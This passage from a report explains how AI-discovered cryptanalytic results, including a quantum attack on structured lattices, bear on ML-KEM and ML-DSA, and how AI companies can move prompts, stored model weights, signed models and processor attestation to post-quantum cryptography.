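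A second result from the same project concerns AES and matters much less, because it leaves the full cipher as strong as before. The attack works only on a version of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. It also assumes that the attacker can have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the same key, which would fill about 650 billion billion one-terabyte disks. Mythos made the best previous attack of this type 200 to 800 times faster, also for about $100,000.

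The two results differed most in how hard they were to check. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a small key and see whether it recovers the key. Mythos needed only a week to find the AES attack, but because nobody can run it, two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

Mythos also found an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack works on 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds and recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed about 2^86 steps. Symmetric ciphers can survive such a large improvement in attacks because their designers add spare rounds. A public-key method depends on a single mathematical problem and has no comparable safety margin except longer keys.

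### Doubts about structured lattices

ML-KEM has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, but cryptographers have long worried about its structured lattices. Cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. Kyber's designers estimated its strength as if the lattice had no structure because, they wrote, the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". Bernstein also points out that the proof linking Kyber to its lattice problem is loose, which leaves room for an attack on Kyber that takes less work than solving the lattice problem.

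Several people have announced quantum attacks on lattices that turned out not to work. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published one, and other researchers found a fatal error in it about a week later. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, still took the episode as a warning, because researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks.

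Two more claims failed this year. In May, a paper by Luo claimed to break ML-KEM and three other lattice methods. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports that two experts independently found fatal flaws in it. One expert showed that the attack on ML-KEM computes a quantity that depends only on the public matrix, so the result is the same for every secret key. In August, a claimed quantum algorithm seemed to threaten both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, fprox examined what the algorithm might affect, and later added "No!" to the title.

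### The attack of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices that reviewers have taken much more seriously. Unreleased Claude models produced the research, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry, which published its assessment on the same day as the attack.

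The attack applies to the kind of arithmetic that ML-KEM uses, with polynomials that have n coefficients, where n is a power of two and X^n counts as −1. Mathematicians call this a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the approximate running time as

n^(poly(k) log n)

Here k is the module rank (the number of polynomials in the secret), and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k, such as k^2 or k^3.

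This surprised cryptographers because the best earlier attacks take exponential time, which grows much faster with n. With k fixed, poly(k) set to 1 for simplicity, and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 256^8, or 2^64, for n = 256, then 512^9, or 2^81, for n = 512, and 2^100 for n = 1,024. Each of these doublings of n adds less than 20 to the exponent. In an exponential-time attack, each doubling would roughly double the exponent, from 64 to 128 and then to 256.

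This is the basis for a strong claim by the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, that the structured problems behind these standards "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He made the claim shortly before the papers appeared, and it concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

ML-KEM, however, becomes stronger by increasing k rather than n. All three versions have n = 256, and k rises from 2 in ML-KEM-512 to 4 in ML-KEM-1024. Raising k makes the new attack require much more computation. If poly(k) were k^2, for example, the exponent would go from 4 × 64 = 256 for ML-KEM-512 to 16 × 64 = 1,024 for ML-KEM-1024. ML-DSA also keeps n at 256 and adds polynomials instead.

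CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would take against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. A quantum computer performing a billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^88 by now. By comparison, breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes at most about 2^26 Toffoli gates.

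FN-DSA, the signature method that NIST has yet to finish, needs closer watching. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists it with ML-KEM and ML-DSA as a method whose strength cryptographers should reassess. Unlike those two, it reaches its higher security level by raising n from 512 to 1,024, and the attack becomes more effective relative to the defense as n grows. But according to Ryan, the attack becomes useful only when n is extremely large, far above 1,024.

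### Could someone make it practical?

CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but is unsure whether they will reduce the cost of breaking the NIST standards. Aaronson's first reaction was that the constants in such algorithms "can be and very often are improved". After reading the paper, he added that the cost also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, as quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The effect on real encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

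His second point is more important than his first. The new algorithm would undercut ML-KEM-512's rated strength of about 2^143 gates only if its exponent fell from more than 1,000 to less than 143. Tuning rarely achieves a reduction that large. Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of about 1,000 between 2012 and 2025, but the same improvement here would lower the exponent by only about 10. Lowering it by more than 850 would take a new mathematical idea, most likely a better dependence on k.

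Someone might find such an idea. If poly(k) were k^3, reducing it to k would cut the exponent to a quarter of its size for ML-KEM-512 and to a sixteenth for ML-KEM-1024. Before this attack, few people expected a quantum computer to break structured lattices in so much less than exponential time, and AI models are now searching for the next improvement.

According to Otto, Anthropic tested whether its method could become a real-world threat and concluded that it couldn't. Anthropic still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in them, according to a Reuters article that Tsai quotes. These positions are consistent because the attack is almost no reason to worry about a conversation that must stay secret until 2030, but gives more reason than before to worry about one that must stay secret until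 2050.

In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results that Anthropic reported and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seems to cover only the published lattice papers, not the secret weaknesses that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed this omission two days later by saying that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and that the new standards rest on different mathematics. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the companies have restricted access to the findings. Nobody had published a faster version of the lattice attack by December 5.

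### The case for unstructured lattices

The other three papers that Anthropic released on November 30 strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on these lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers.

A failed search for weaknesses in an algorithm is good evidence of its security only if the search was thorough. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which cryptographic methods withstood the attacks, and how much effort they spent on each. One copy of Mythos working on HAWK gave up on an idea that worked, so a short search that finds nothing is not reassuring.

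Aaronson asked in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for a problem with less structure to exploit, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Efficiency is a reasonable answer for ordinary web traffic, because a busy server using an unstructured method such as FrodoKEM would have to handle larger keys and slower operations on every connection.

Extra data and delay matter much less for a key that protects a model's weights, because a key service sends such a key only when a new server starts. An additional 30 kilobytes and a millisecond or two would make no difference.

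### Attacks that need no quantum computer

Another line of attack on lattices uses ordinary computers and depends on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which yes-or-no variables must satisfy conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With N variables there are 2^N combinations. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis every method still takes time exponential in N. OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026, that its AI had disproved the hypothesis (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

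Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, applies the result to lattices. The listed author is ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack writes out every bit of the unknown secret and errors, and every step of the multiplication, as a network of yes-or-no conditions. It then hands the network to OpenAI's algorithm. If the network has size N, the running time is about

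2^(N / √(log N))

apart from a constant in the exponent. This is slightly less than exponential, because the exponent grows a little more slowly than N. The saving increases extremely slowly. With N = 2^16 the square root is 4, and to raise it to 8, N would have to be 2^64.

For any network that a computer could store, the algorithm saves nothing over trying every combination. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer. The version with the best theoretical bound needs a puzzle with at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Smart's paper also concludes that these thresholds rule out any concrete size at which the attack would beat existing attacks.

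So this attack doesn't affect which standard to choose today. Even if it did, it wouldn't favour unstructured lattices, because Smart's paper extends the method to them too. As with Anthropic's quantum algorithm, the concern is that someone may find a related method with far better constants.

### What to do about the doubts

CIRG recommends continuing the migration. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with a tiny fraction of the computation that the new attack on ML-KEM needs, so an organisation that waits for certainty about lattices keeps using much weaker cryptography. Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data by making a mistake in a hurried key change than by leaving their keys alone.

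CIRG also recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For key exchange, moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds only 864 bytes to a connection and about a hundredth of a millisecond of computing time. It also raises k from 3 to 4, which makes the new attack harder by an enormous factor.

Caution matters more for key exchange than for signatures, because changing the algorithm later can't protect a conversation that someone has already recorded. Key exchange also has fewer alternatives. SLH-DSA could replace ML-DSA today, but HQC, the planned backup for ML-KEM, isn't ready. HQC isn't based on lattices, but like ML-KEM it uses a repeating structure to keep its keys small. Classic McEliece avoids that structure, but its public key is much larger. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more designs of different types, even if they are less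 efficient.

Using a new design before others have tested it would bring back the risk that SIKE and HAWK illustrate. In *Support for modern cryptographic algorithms in Workers*, the network company Cloudflare says the nine signature candidates that NIST advanced show great potential, but it argues for using ML-DSA in the meantime. The attack on HAWK supports that advice. CIRG's last recommendation is to build systems so that one algorithm can quickly replace another, which limits the damage if any of these choices turns out badly.

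### Hybrid or ML-KEM alone

A hybrid scheme combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. In the usual version, the phone and the server run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange side by side. They feed both shared secrets into a hash-based function that produces the AES keys, so someone who knows only one secret can't calculate them. The elliptic-curve exchange adds just 64 bytes to the connection.

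SIKE shows the benefit of combining a new algorithm with an established one. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested it on real web connections, always together with an elliptic-curve exchange. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break the elliptic-curve exchange to read them.

The NSA says in its 2024 FAQ on CNSA 2.0 that it has confidence in the suite's algorithms and doesn't require hybrids for security. It allows them where the available products, compatibility with other systems or a protocol's rules make them necessary, as long as the combination includes the approved post-quantum method. Its main objection is that hybrids add complexity, which gives programmers more to get wrong, and security products fail more often because of programming and configuration errors than because someone breaks the algorithm. Organisations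 will also need a second migration to remove the elliptic curve. The security agencies of Germany and France, however, generally recommend hybrids.

The NSA has a good point about programming errors. Anthropic reports that Mythos had found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it attacked HAWK. However, a mistake in one of a well-designed hybrid's two calculations shouldn't make it less secure, unless the mistake lets an attacker into the rest of the program. Most servers also already have well-tested elliptic-curve code.

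How much a hybrid helps depends on which method fails and what kind of computer breaks it. The table assumes that the attacker has recorded the connection.

| What fails | ML-KEM alone | Elliptic curve with ML-KEM | ML-KEM with HQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves only | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| ML-KEM, to an ordinary computer | Exposed | Safe until someone can break the elliptic curve | Safe |
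| ML-KEM, to a quantum computer | Exposed | Exposed | Safe |

The bottom row is the relevant one for Anthropic's lattice attack. Aaronson gives three reasons why that attack is no imminent danger. The weakest is that systems generally combine structured lattices with another method. In the usual hybrid that method is an elliptic curve, which a quantum computer large enough to run even a greatly improved version of the lattice attack could break in minutes. The hybrid therefore protects data if an ordinary computer unexpectedly breaks ML-KEM, as happened with SIKE, but not against progress on the quantum attack that has just lowered confidence in ML-KEM.

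Even the protection against ordinary computers may be weaker than it was. Valsorda infers that the weaknesses AI companies have kept secret affect 256-bit elliptic curves, the size that most hybrids use. Soghoian notes that Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, is broken, although cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. If this is right, many hybrids are in effect only as secure as ML-KEM alone.

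CIRG's wording deals with this problem, because it encourages hybrids of schemes "based on different mathematical foundations" without requiring one of them to be an elliptic curve. Combining ML-KEM with HQC would send about 16 kilobytes per connection, which is a noticeable addition to short web requests, and products will have to wait for the HQC standard. For a user's question to a chatbot, ML-KEM with an elliptic curve is a sensible choice for now, because the curve adds so little and protects the message if ML-KEM is broken the way SIKE was. For the few messages that carry the key to a model trained on patient records, a company could reasonably use two post-quantum methods, such as ML-KEM and FrodoKEM. Both use lattices, so FrodoKEM would help if someone learned to exploit the structure in ML-KEM, but a general attack on lattices would defeat both.

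## Moving AI services and stored models to the new algorithms

An AI company can move most of its service to post-quantum cryptography by updating software, because the new algorithms run on the processors it already has. Key exchange has moved fastest. Most browser traffic to Cloudflare's network already uses a hybrid key exchange that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method. Connections between servers are changing more slowly, and public websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

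### A hybrid handshake, step by step

*Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) specifies three hybrid key agreements for TLS 1.3. For general use, it recommends X25519MLKEM768, which combines the X25519 elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM-768.

When the user's phone connects to the AI service, it creates a key pair for each method and sends both public keys in its opening message. The ML-KEM key takes 1,184 bytes and the X25519 key 32, for a total of 1,216. The server checks that the ML-KEM key is well formed and uses it to encapsulate a random 32-byte secret. It also creates its own X25519 key pair and computes a second 32-byte secret from its private key and the phone's public key. It sends back the 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext and its 32-byte X25519 public key, for a total of 1,120 bytes. The phone can then compute the same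 two secrets. The two sides exchange 2,336 bytes of key material in all, compared with 64 for X25519 alone.

Both sides then join the two secrets into one 64-byte string, with the ML-KEM secret first, and derive the AES keys from it using TLS 1.3's normal function. An attacker who breaks X25519 with Shor's algorithm learns only the last 32 bytes, and the first 32 still have 2^256 possible values.

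Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that joining two secrets like this may not be secure in other protocols, because the security analysis depends on how TLS 1.3 uses the full record of the handshake. An AI company that designs its own protocol for sending a model's key to a TEE therefore shouldn't simply copy this step.

For organisations that must use ML-KEM-1024, another of the hybrids combines it with the P-384 curve, and each side then sends 1,665 bytes.

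The phone has to choose a key exchange method before it receives any information about what the server supports. If the server requires a different one, the phone has to start again, which adds a round trip. The longer opening message seldom causes an outright failure. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit report in *Automatic Key Exchange* that about 0.34% of the servers Cloudflare scanned couldn't complete a handshake that began with a post-quantum key.

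### How much traffic uses it

Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and its customers' websites over two secure connections that look like one. The first runs from the visitor to Cloudflare, and the second runs from Cloudflare to the customer's own machine, called the origin server. Each has its own handshake and keys.

The visitors' side has changed quickly. At the start of 2024, Cloudflare measured support for post-quantum encryption among visitors' software at under 3%. By late October 2025, more than half of human traffic used it, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). On September 29, 2026, Cloudflare put the share at about 70% of browser traffic, but estimated that only about 15% of its customers' origin servers used the hybrid (GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026)). By early December, the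 visitors' share had reached 73% of human connections, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). For origin servers, Ahmad and colleagues give 12.8% in early September, up from 0.5% in 2023.

Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* explains that the company has switched on the hybrid for every website it serves, so the remaining 27% of human connections must come mostly from visitors with older software. The 73% figure excludes automated traffic. Many businesses use AI models through their own software instead of a browser, so the figure may be a poor guide to how well their prompts are protected.

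### A prompt that crosses several connections

A prompt may travel from the phone to a gateway such as Cloudflare's, then to the AI company's front server, the server that runs the model, and a database that stores the conversation. In an ordinary service, each machine decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the next connection. If even one of those four connections uses only X25519 instead of the hybrid, an attacker who recorded that connection can eventually read the whole prompt.

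As GeekRadar points out, the 70% figure counts requests and the 15% figure counts servers, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that 55% of prompts lose their protection at the gateway. Suppose one popular AI service supports the hybrid and receives 99% of all requests, while 99 little-used websites without it share the rest. Only 1% of the servers support the hybrid, but 99% of the requests can have it on both connections. The 15% figure therefore can't show whether any particular AI service is protected.

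Many operators have yet to update the origin servers behind the gateway. The connections between the gateway and those servers may be better targets than the phone's connection to the gateway, because one key exchange can cover many users' prompts. Connections inside a data centre are harder for an outsider to record, but many origin servers are in a different building from the gateway or on another company's network.

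Some services, such as Meta's for WhatsApp, encrypt the prompt all the way from the phone to a TEE. If that encryption uses a hybrid key exchange, it matters much less whether the connections in between are up to date.

### Changing the keys for stored weights

The company encrypts its two-terabyte weights file with AES under a random 32-byte key, called the data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key. The wrapped data key is small enough to keep next to the file. To load the model, a server needs the key service to unwrap the data key and send it.

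If the wrapping key is an AES key that stays inside the key service, a quantum computer does not threaten anything in storage. The company then only has to protect the data key while it is being sent to the server.

If the company wrapped the data key with an RSA public key, perhaps to share the model with a partner, the wrapped key is the weak point. The company can fix this without re-encrypting the weights by unwrapping the data key with the RSA private key, wrapping it again with a post-quantum method, and deleting the old wrapped key.

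With ML-KEM, the company wraps the data key with AES under an encapsulated secret and stores the wrapped key with the ML-KEM ciphertext. It would wrap the key the same way to deliver it to a server. With ML-KEM-768, the wrapped key and ciphertext together take a little over 1,100 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048.

Whether a new wrapping is enough depends on what an attacker already has. The table assumes that the old wrapping used RSA.

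| Already copied by an attacker | Wrapping the data key again | Encrypting the file again with a new data key |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Enough, once the old wrapped key is gone | Unnecessary |
| The encrypted file | Enough, once the old wrapped key is gone | Unnecessary |
| The old wrapped key | Not enough | Enough, once the old encrypted file is gone |
| Both | Too late | Too late |

In the last case, the company cannot protect the copies that the attacker already holds by changing its storage. A recording of the data key being sent to a server counts as a copy of the old wrapped key if the delivery relied on RSA or elliptic curves.

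The company also has to find its own copies of the old file and the old wrapped key, because a thief who stole a backup tape holding both would have everything the table's last row describes.

A company that can't rule out a leak of the wrapped key should encrypt the weights again, because two terabytes take only about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second. At that speed, a ten-petabyte archive of training data would take one machine about two months, so the company might start with the data that must stay secret longest, such as patient records.

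### Signed models and software updates

Encryption keeps the weights secret, but a server must also verify that it is loading the right ones. Someone who can write to the company's storage and has the data key could replace the medical model with a version that gives dangerous advice about one drug.

To prevent this, the company can hash each of the model's files, list the hashes in a short document called a manifest, and sign it. Before loading the model, the server hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

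Only the signature needs replacing, since the hashes would withstand a quantum computer. The company can re-sign all its old manifests with ML-DSA without changing the model files. It should do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because they would then no longer show that an archived model is genuine.

Adding new signatures doesn't help while servers still accept the old ones on their own. An attacker could alter the weights, forge an RSA signature on a new manifest and leave out the ML-DSA signature. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same kind of attack, called a downgrade attack, on connections. An attacker between two servers removes the offer of a post-quantum certificate, then presents a forged elliptic-curve one. The reliable defence is to stop accepting the old signatures and certificates.

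A company has to switch its software updates to ML-DSA signatures in a particular order. It first sends out an update, signed with the old key, that installs the new public key and the code to check ML-DSA signatures. For a while it signs each update with both keys, so that machines that missed the first update can catch up. A final update then removes the old key. The first update has to reach every machine before forgery becomes possible, because otherwise a forger could send an update that installs the forger's own public key.

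### Why certificates lag behind

All the post-quantum connections in Cloudflare's 73% still use RSA or elliptic-curve certificates. One reason is that delaying the switch to post-quantum certificates does less harm, since a forged certificate can't expose past conversations. That argument would be much weaker if Valsorda is right about flaws in 256-bit elliptic curves.

The other main reason is size, which Żarski and colleagues calculated at about 9.9 kilobytes per connection with ML-DSA-44. Merkle Tree Certificates, a design still in development at the IETF, would reduce this. According to GeekRadar, a certificate authority adds a record of each website's name and public key to a log. The authority and another trusted party then sign a checkpoint for the log, which browsers can download separately and reuse for many websites.

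The website then only has to prove that its record is in the log, which it does with a short list of hashes, much as an LMS signature shows that a one-time key belongs to the main public key. In a tree of a billion records, the proof would have 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. Adding an ML-DSA-44 public key and the server's own signature brings the total to about 4.7 kilobytes, half as much as before. A browser without the right checkpoint would still need a longer certificate that includes the large signatures.

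Cloudflare plans to become a certificate authority and issue these certificates from early 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that the company has applied to four root programs, which keep the lists of authorities that browsers and operating systems trust. Cloudflare has tested the design with Google's Chrome but still needs Chrome's approval, so it may issue the certificates some time before ordinary browsers accept them.

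A company doesn't need a browser maker's approval for connections between its own servers. Valenta and Guthrie announce in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that Cloudflare and an origin server can already use post-quantum methods to prove their identities to each other. An AI company that runs both its gateway and its model servers could do the same, and could refuse RSA and elliptic-curve certificates between them years before public websites can.

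### What AI and cloud companies have said

On December 2, 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the US government's call for a faster move to NIST's algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic each published the same two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In it, the companies promise to support other organisations and governments. They don't mention prompts, model weights, TEEs or any specific AI service, and they give no dates.

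The statement is therefore not evidence that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, or any AI service from the other signatories, has post-quantum protection from end to end. Anthropic and OpenAI later planned to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, which implies that each still had work to do in December.

Customers can check the first connection themselves. Cloudflare Radar has a public tool that starts a handshake with any server and shows which key exchange the server chooses. Radar lists Chrome and Edge from version 131 and Firefox from version 132 as browsers that support the hybrid key exchange. But if an AI service sits behind Cloudflare, the tool tests only the connection to Cloudflare. The customer has to ask the provider about the connections beyond that point, the delivery of model keys, and the wrapping of stored data. Large customers may be able to insist on answers.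 According to GeekRadar, Cloudflare will require its own critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography.

### Crypto-agility in practice

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly. Żarski and colleagues cite HAWK's withdrawal as a reason to plan for it. For this, a company needs an inventory of the algorithms it uses, software libraries it can swap, and a tested way to switch algorithms.

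Watching ordinary traffic isn't enough to compile an inventory. Many servers that support the hybrid will accept plain X25519 if the other side offers it first, so their traffic doesn't show that they support the hybrid. Cloudflare now tests each origin server daily by offering one method at a time, and has found thousands of servers whose post-quantum support it couldn't see before. An AI company's inventory also has to cover items that no network test can find, such as wrapped keys in backups and the public keys inside update programs.

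Replacing a library is easiest when the rest of the program requests a secure connection without naming an algorithm. Recent versions of OpenSSL, BoringSSL and rustls, three widely used TLS libraries, include the hybrid. However, Ahmad and colleagues warn that an old setting that lists the permitted curves can override the new default, so an updated server may keep using X25519 alone. Storage can also be a problem, because a database column designed for a 256-byte RSA-wrapped key is too small for the 1,100 bytes that ML-KEM needs.

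Cloudflare is changing its origin connections carefully. It tries the new hybrid method on a small share of a server's traffic, watches for failures and repeated handshakes, and goes back to the old method if repeats rise above their usual level. Of the first million or so domains, about 33% now prefer the hybrid, 64% stayed with X25519 and 3% use another curve. Among the servers Cloudflare scanned, the share of connections that had to start again fell from about 52% to 3.7%, so the new system made many connections faster and safer.

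Switching off the old method is riskier. If an operator allows only the hybrid and the server doesn't support it, every TLS 1.3 connection to that server fails. An AI company can find such problems by rehearsing the change on a copy of its service: disabling one algorithm, issuing new keys, rewrapping the data keys, and checking that the model still loads and answers prompts. The rehearsal should include restoring an old backup, because a company that deletes its RSA private key too early could lock itself out of its weights.

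## Replacing the keys built into processors

An AI company can update its own software, but the attestation signatures that prove a trusted execution environment (TEE) is genuine depend on code and keys that the chip maker fixes at the factory. Chip makers have started by replacing the signatures on firmware. Attestation signatures are harder to change, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't name a processor in their published plans that will sign its attestation reports with a post-quantum method.

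### What the factory fixes

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors, graphics chips and other data-centre parts. Microsoft established it in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. The draft specification for version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes what a chip receives at the factory and what can change later.

The code that checks a chip's first piece of firmware is in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture. The chip's fuses, tiny elements that the factory can permanently burn, hold hashes of the public keys that this code accepts. The chip has more than one key hash so that the maker can retire a leaked key and switch to the next. But a spare key for a post-quantum signature method is useless unless the ROM also contains code to check those signatures.

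The factory also burns a random secret into each chip. The chip derives its identity key pair from this secret and sends the public key to the factory's signing machine, which returns a certificate. The maker can't renew this certificate, which expires on the last day of 9999.

The table shows what a maker could change in a server that is already in use.

| Part | Where it is | Can an update change it? |
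|---|---|---|
| First boot check | ROM | No |
| Hashes of the firmware-signing keys | Fuses | Only by switching to a spare from the factory |
| Later firmware | Flash memory or disk | Yes, if the boot code accepts its signature |
| The chip's secret | Fuses | No, but firmware may be able to derive new keys from it |
| The chip's certificate | The server or the maker's website | Only if the maker can verify the new public key |
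| Key service | Ordinary computers | Yes |

The secret built into a processor is only a random number, so it could in principle produce an ML-DSA key as well as an elliptic-curve one. AMD might be able to do this with a firmware update, because its chips derive their signing keys from such a secret and its certificate service already covers firmware that doesn't exist yet. On Intel servers, a small protected program creates the attestation key, and Intel could replace that program. Neither company's published plans mention such an update.

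NVIDIA's chips look harder to change. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell graphics chip, and neither software nor firmware can access it. If that key works only with an elliptic curve, as the older H100's does, firmware can't turn it into an ML-DSA key.

A new attestation key would stop an outsider with a quantum computer from forging reports from a public certificate alone. But it would not fix the first boot check, because the ROM would keep accepting RSA signatures for the life of the chip. A dishonest cloud operator could still load forged firmware onto the server and use it to take the new key.

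Caliptra's versions show the limits of updating. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 1.2 firmware runs on hardware built to the 1.0 and 1.1 designs, but version 2.0, the first to support ML-DSA signatures on its firmware, needs 2.0 hardware and new ROM code.

### Firmware signatures first

The firmware signature has to change first because forged firmware could leak even a post-quantum attestation key.

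LMS, the hash-based method, is well suited to signing firmware because only the maker has to keep track of used keys. A maker that released new firmware every day would take about 2,700 years to use up a million one-time keys. D'Onghia and Lioy cite a comparison of NIST's post-quantum signature methods in which the hash-based ones performed best at checking signatures, which matters because slow checks could delay a server's start.

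A chip can support LMS without using it. In Caliptra's specification, a fuse setting determines whether the chip checks LMS signatures. The chip includes this setting in a hash in one of its certificates, so a key service could refuse a chip whose maker had left the check off.

### Attestation signatures

LMS is a poor choice for attestation because the chip itself would have to sign. A server that attested once a second would use up a million one-time keys in 12 days. The chip could also reuse a key if a fault erased its record of used keys.

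ML-DSA has neither problem. In the Caliptra 2.1 draft, each certificate has two signatures, one using ECDSA on the P-384 curve and one using ML-DSA-87. The draft is unfinished, and its tables of certificate fields still list only ECDSA. The hardware design came out in October 2025, according to Menting's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (2025). It includes a circuit that Microsoft developed for ML-DSA and ML-KEM.

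CHIPS Alliance says this circuit has countermeasures against side-channel attacks, which recover keys from measurements such as a chip's power use. D'Onghia and Lioy list such attacks as a weakness of ML-DSA. These attacks are a particular concern on rented servers, where the operator has access to the hardware.

The TPM, the separate security component in many servers, is also changing. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines it, released version 185 of the TPM 2.0 specification. The new version adds ML-KEM for the endorsement key, which identifies the TPM, and ML-DSA for the attestation keys that sign its reports. ML-DSA signs a whole message instead of a short hash, so the specification also adds commands for signing messages of any length.

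Products will take longer. In June, Savage said the reference code was unfinished and manufacturing would come afterwards. By August, the group had defined two labels (Trusted Computing Group, *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?*, 2026). A "PQC-ready" TPM already meets the new requirements, and a "PQC-upgradable" one can meet them after an update. The update process must itself resist quantum attack, or a forger could use it to install altered code. The group was still preparing its certification programme for these TPMs.

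### A prototype in Keylime

In *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy added ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, an open-source system that repeatedly checks servers and other devices while they run. No post-quantum TPM was on sale, so they used a software TPM inside an Arm processor's TEE and emulated the Arm board on a laptop. They also had to modify the Linux component that records which programs run, because it looked for a TPM before theirs had started.

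| Method | Private key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Creating an attestation key | Producing a signed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 | 15.97 s | 0.72 s |
| ECDSA P-256 | 32 | 64 | 12.72 s | 0.28 s |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,896 | 4,627 | 11.86 s | 0.72 s |

In tests by Vaccaro and colleagues, a report took 2.6 times as long with ML-DSA as with ECDSA, the method that current TEEs use. Their conclusion that ML-DSA adds no overhead is true only in comparison with RSA. The tests used emulation, so the absolute times are a poor guide to real chips. On a desktop processor, an ML-DSA-87 signature takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

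The larger private key could be a problem for TPMs, which have little memory, although a chip can store a 32-byte seed and rebuild the key when needed. The prototype shows that the software can handle ML-DSA, but not how well a small security chip would run it or resist side-channel attacks.

### Certificates, verifiers and key services

Post-quantum reports are of little use until every signature between the chip and the key service is also post-quantum. In the NIST draft *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) build an example in which an Intel TEE on Microsoft's cloud runs an encrypted model that estimates a patient's diabetes risk from eight inputs.

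The program inside the TEE creates an RSA key pair. Intel's online attestation service checks the chip's report and returns a token that contains the program's public key. The program forwards the token to a key service, which compares it with a policy and fetches the model's key. The key service encrypts the model's key with a new AES key and encrypts that AES key with the program's RSA public key. The program can then decrypt the model.

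In this design the key service relies on the token, so an attacker who could forge a token wouldn't need to forge the chip's report. A new processor therefore wouldn't stop an attacker from stealing a model if the tokens were still signed with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. The draft, open for comments until July 2026, doesn't mention post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who copies the example for a new AI service will have to replace the RSA step later.

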